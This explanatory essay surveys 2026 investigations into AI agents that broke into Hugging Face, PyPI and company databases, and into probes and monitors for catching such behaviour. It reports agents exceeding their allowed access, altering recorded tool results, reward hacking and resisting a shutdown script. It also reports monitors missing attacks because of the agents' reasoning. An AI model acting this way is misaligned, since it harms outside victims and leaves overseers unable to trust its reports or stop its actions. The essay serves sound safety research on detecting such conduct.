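In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, called for investigations into such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to establish the "motives" behind the misbehaviour and how those motives arose in training and use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published a month later, addressed the motive for the Hugging Face attack.

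Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an improvised message board. They inferred the agents' motives from this text, without examining activations. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the researchers could not question it or run it again.

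The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to break into this way. Within hours, some of the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they held back because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag by other means. They attacked Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer rather than to steal answers.

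METR also had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely and thinks the two motives were often hard to separate. The fact that the agents already had the flags is therefore better evidence than the percentages.

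About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had altered. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the alterations METR found were small experiments, though it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The alterations cast more doubt on the record of the agents' actions than on their written reasoning, which they did not seem interested in altering. One agent wondered whether anyone logged the reasoning. That makes the reasoning more credible, because the agents had less incentive to write it for an audience, but it could still omit things that influenced them.

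One weakness of the analysis was that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and the same model had run about 5% of the agents. Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many of them thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose, and the risks they took may not mean that they cared more about helping their peers than about getting a high score. One with a lot of time left agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its chances of passing might already be close to zero. Another, which still hoped to pass, removed a device that would have sent the others information about the scorer,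 because the device might have interfered with its own result.

These choices suggest that the balance between the two aims depended on the stakes. To measure that balance, researchers would have to run the same model with different chances of passing, which METR could not do. Its investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The report therefore supports a claim about what drove hundreds of agents in one unusual situation, where they had long runs, impossible tasks and a way to communicate, but it does not establish what the model aims for elsewhere.

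### Correcting a claim about what Claude believed

Anthropic had similar incidents, but it could rerun the models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. At first, Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of a simulation, as it had often written.

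In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident in the assessment, which the first search had missed.

In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that all this was simulated. But when the researchers showed each tool result to a fresh copy of the model without the earlier conversation, the copy judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.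 So the model could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently during the task.

The most informative experiments edited a transcript just before a key decision and ran the model from that point many times.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Behaviour measured | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Acting outside the test environment | About 45% | About 45% |
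| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Acting against the target | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the target's system forbidding access | Acting against the target | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note to the model forbidding access | Acting against the target | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its reasoning that the target was real | Stopping the attack | 5.5% | 100% |

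With the signs of a real internet, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real about 88% of the time, up from 11%, but it was no less likely to act. Its stated belief therefore had little effect on its choice, contrary to the assumption in the July explanation. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line said unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

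Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on its attacks, while signs that the attack was unauthorised greatly reduced them. Someone who saw only the actions might attribute the same disregard for real victims to both models. The edits show that the models responded to different information, which matters for preventing another incident.

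A single episode can be misleading. In the original transcript, the internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. But when the researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have about a 68% chance of stopping within 20 stretches. If the decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

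These experiments support claims about what drives behaviour across variations of one situation, which are broader than any claim a single explanation can support. But each replay began with a long record of the model attacking things, which affected what it did next. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when given immediately before the decision, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier.

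### What the internal evidence added

Anthropic also checked whether Mythos 5's activations matched its statements. The model called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) an autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The researchers also used a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. Words expressing uncertainty, such as "probably", registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results suggest the model was less certain than it appeared.

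The autoencoder also indicated that the model was rationalising in 103 of its 2,430 answers to follow-up questions in which it said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. It sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that, on a more innocent reading, the model was writing an argument for continuing and the autoencoder was just describing the text.

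The researchers used a comparison to try to rule out this kind of false signal in the internal research model. When they asked the model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers but carried on anyway in 210 of those. Ten of the 210 showed signs of rationalisation, while answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped showed no reliable sign of it. But if the comparison group was only the other 15 answers, a signal that occurs in 5% of answers would be absent from all 15 about half the time by chance.

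Anthropic calls the internal evidence only weakly suggestive. It trusts the model's written reasoning and answers more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is a little uncomfortable, since trusting the model's statements led to the July mistake. Most of the correction came from showing the model evidence out of context and from editing transcripts, neither of which relies on the model's account of its own motives. The activations added a reason to doubt Mythos 5's sincerity but did not settle the question.

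The investigation also did not find a root cause like the one behind the language switches. Anthropic searched the model's training for biased reasoning, in which a model argues its way around a constraint. The most common form was deciding that the tests would not check for a violation, which resembles what the score-seeker would do. Mild examples appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% later. The decline counts against the simple explanation that training steadily rewarded such reasoning, although the mild examples may have little to do with the severe case.

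The company had found no sign of behaviour this serious in its tests before release. In a simulation built afterwards to resemble the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are hard to interpret because every run with severe harm included a stated belief that at least part of the situation was fake, and in a simulation that belief is correct.

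### Checking each run as it happens

A company can also check each run for signs of misbehaviour instead of establishing what the model is trying to do overall. If the company can detect cheating in time to stop it, it doesn't have to know whether the model is trying to help or to get a high score.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes for this purpose. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developers intended, for example by exploiting a faulty test. Goodfire looked for it in three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks, and found it in 50–96% of runs. Its broad definition includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently, so these figures don't mean that the models tampered with a grader in most runs.

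To find an internal signal that accompanies hacking, Goodfire used simple artificial examples of computer code and a method called difference in means:

d = (average activation on examples with hacking) − (average activation on examples without it)

The result, d, is a direction in the space of activations. In the simplest kind of probe, the score for a new activation h is h · d, which is higher when h points further in the direction of d. Calculating this score takes much less computation than having a second language model read the whole run.

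To work out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for ordinary web text that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither resembles the coding examples, so the direction seems to represent something more general. But both passages are about gaming a test, so the direction might also activate when a model notices a loophole and refuses to use it. A good test of the probe therefore has to include honest runs in which the model considers cheating.

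Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond the data used to train them and catch cases missed by AI monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Both results matter because a company can't train a probe on every kind of hack in advance, and a model may hack without writing about it. They suggest that the signal accompanies hacking in varied situations, but not that it causes the hacking.

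A probe's alarms are also less useful when hacking is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. If half of all runs involve hacking, about 99% of its alarms are correct. If only one run in 10,000 does, as with the score-seeker, fewer than 1% are correct, and someone has to review more than a hundred alarms to find each real hack.

Companies can use the probe's alarms to stop a run or to find the faulty tests and impossible tasks that encourage hacking, as Goodfire suggests. Penalising the model for setting off the probe is riskier, because training might teach it to hack in ways the probe doesn't detect. Repairing the tests removes the reason to hack and leaves the probe useful as an independent check.

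Anthropic's incidents show that what a monitor flags can depend heavily on whether it reads the model's written reasoning. One monitor, an AI system that reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, though this would produce more false alarms.

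Monitoring also has to happen early enough to stop an action. Anthropic tested a classifier that checks each proposed action before a coding agent carries it out. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise.

Using a monitor means relying on a claim that it will recognise misbehaviour in future runs, rather than on a claim about the model's overall aim. The claim about the monitor is usually easier to test because it concerns particular acts. But it can be wrong for the same reasons as a claim about the model, including rare triggers and behaviour unlike anything in the tests.

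### The debate over reliable detection

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more ambitious goal than monitoring, a test comparable to a brain scan that would reveal whether a new model tended to deceive people or seek power. He wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. The main reason for examining a model's internals was that a model that hides its aims may behave well whenever people are watching. Amodei also compared interpretability to a held-out exam, which can provide independent evidence of whether other safety training has worked if developers don't train the model to pass it.

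A few weeks later, Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. Existing tools leave part of a model's computation unexplained, and researchers often can't tell whether an explanation is right. Failing to find deception is therefore weak evidence that there is none. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to represent its plans in ways the tools miss. Nanda did not think behavioural tests would be reliable either. He recommended combining imperfect methods, including interpretability, so that a model would have to get past all of them.

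Amodei's argument is strongest where behaviour gives no clue, and Nanda's doubts don't remove the need for evidence in those cases. Both thought interpretability was worth pursuing, but they disagreed about whether to expect it to serve as a final test. The results since then mostly favour Nanda. Without access to the training data, agents usually failed to find a planted objective, even with autoencoders. In the Mythos 5 case, the internal evidence was inconclusive even though investigators already knew which transcript to study. Amodei's target date has not passed, but reliably detecting most problems would require much better results than these.

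In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team would choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test now and which stand in for the problems they ultimately care about. Nanda described this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a way to ground the work in results on today's models.

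The team had reason to doubt that a more detailed picture of a model would necessarily be more useful. Earlier in 2025, it had found that simple linear probes recognised unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. Simple methods had also helped with a question about aims. Gemini 2.5 Pro had sometimes interfered with a script that would shut down its computer before it had finished a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was just prioritising the task. They tested this without needing an attribution graph, by changing the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown came first, and the resistance disappeared.

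One objection to the pragmatic approach is that success on today's proxy tasks may not carry over to the most important problem, a capable model that deliberately hides its aims. In a field that rewards quick results, researchers might improve their monitors every year without getting closer to solving that problem. The pragmatic reply is that ambitious projects face the same uncertainty with less feedback, since researchers can spend years on a detailed account of a model without learning whether it would help them detect any problems. Google DeepMind's team argued that more researchers, at the margin, should work the way it did, not that everyone should abandon ambitious projects.

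Anthropic's investigations in 2026 show the appeal of studying particular behaviours without first reverse-engineering the whole model. Investigators traced the language switches in Opus 4.6 to faulty data without a complete account of how the model worked. In the Mythos 5 incident, edited replays showed which evidence changed the model's actions, though the root cause remained unknown.

Neither monitoring a model nor finding the causes of particular behaviours brings a company closer to showing that the model never does something. Monitoring can limit the harm from a model that seeks high scores, and root-cause work can remove some of the conditions that produce one, but a company that relies on these methods has to keep monitoring. Chris Olah hopes to rule out a behaviour by listing everything a model can represent. If this worked, it would cover inputs that no monitor has seen, and that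 possibility is the best remaining argument for continuing some of the ambitious work.
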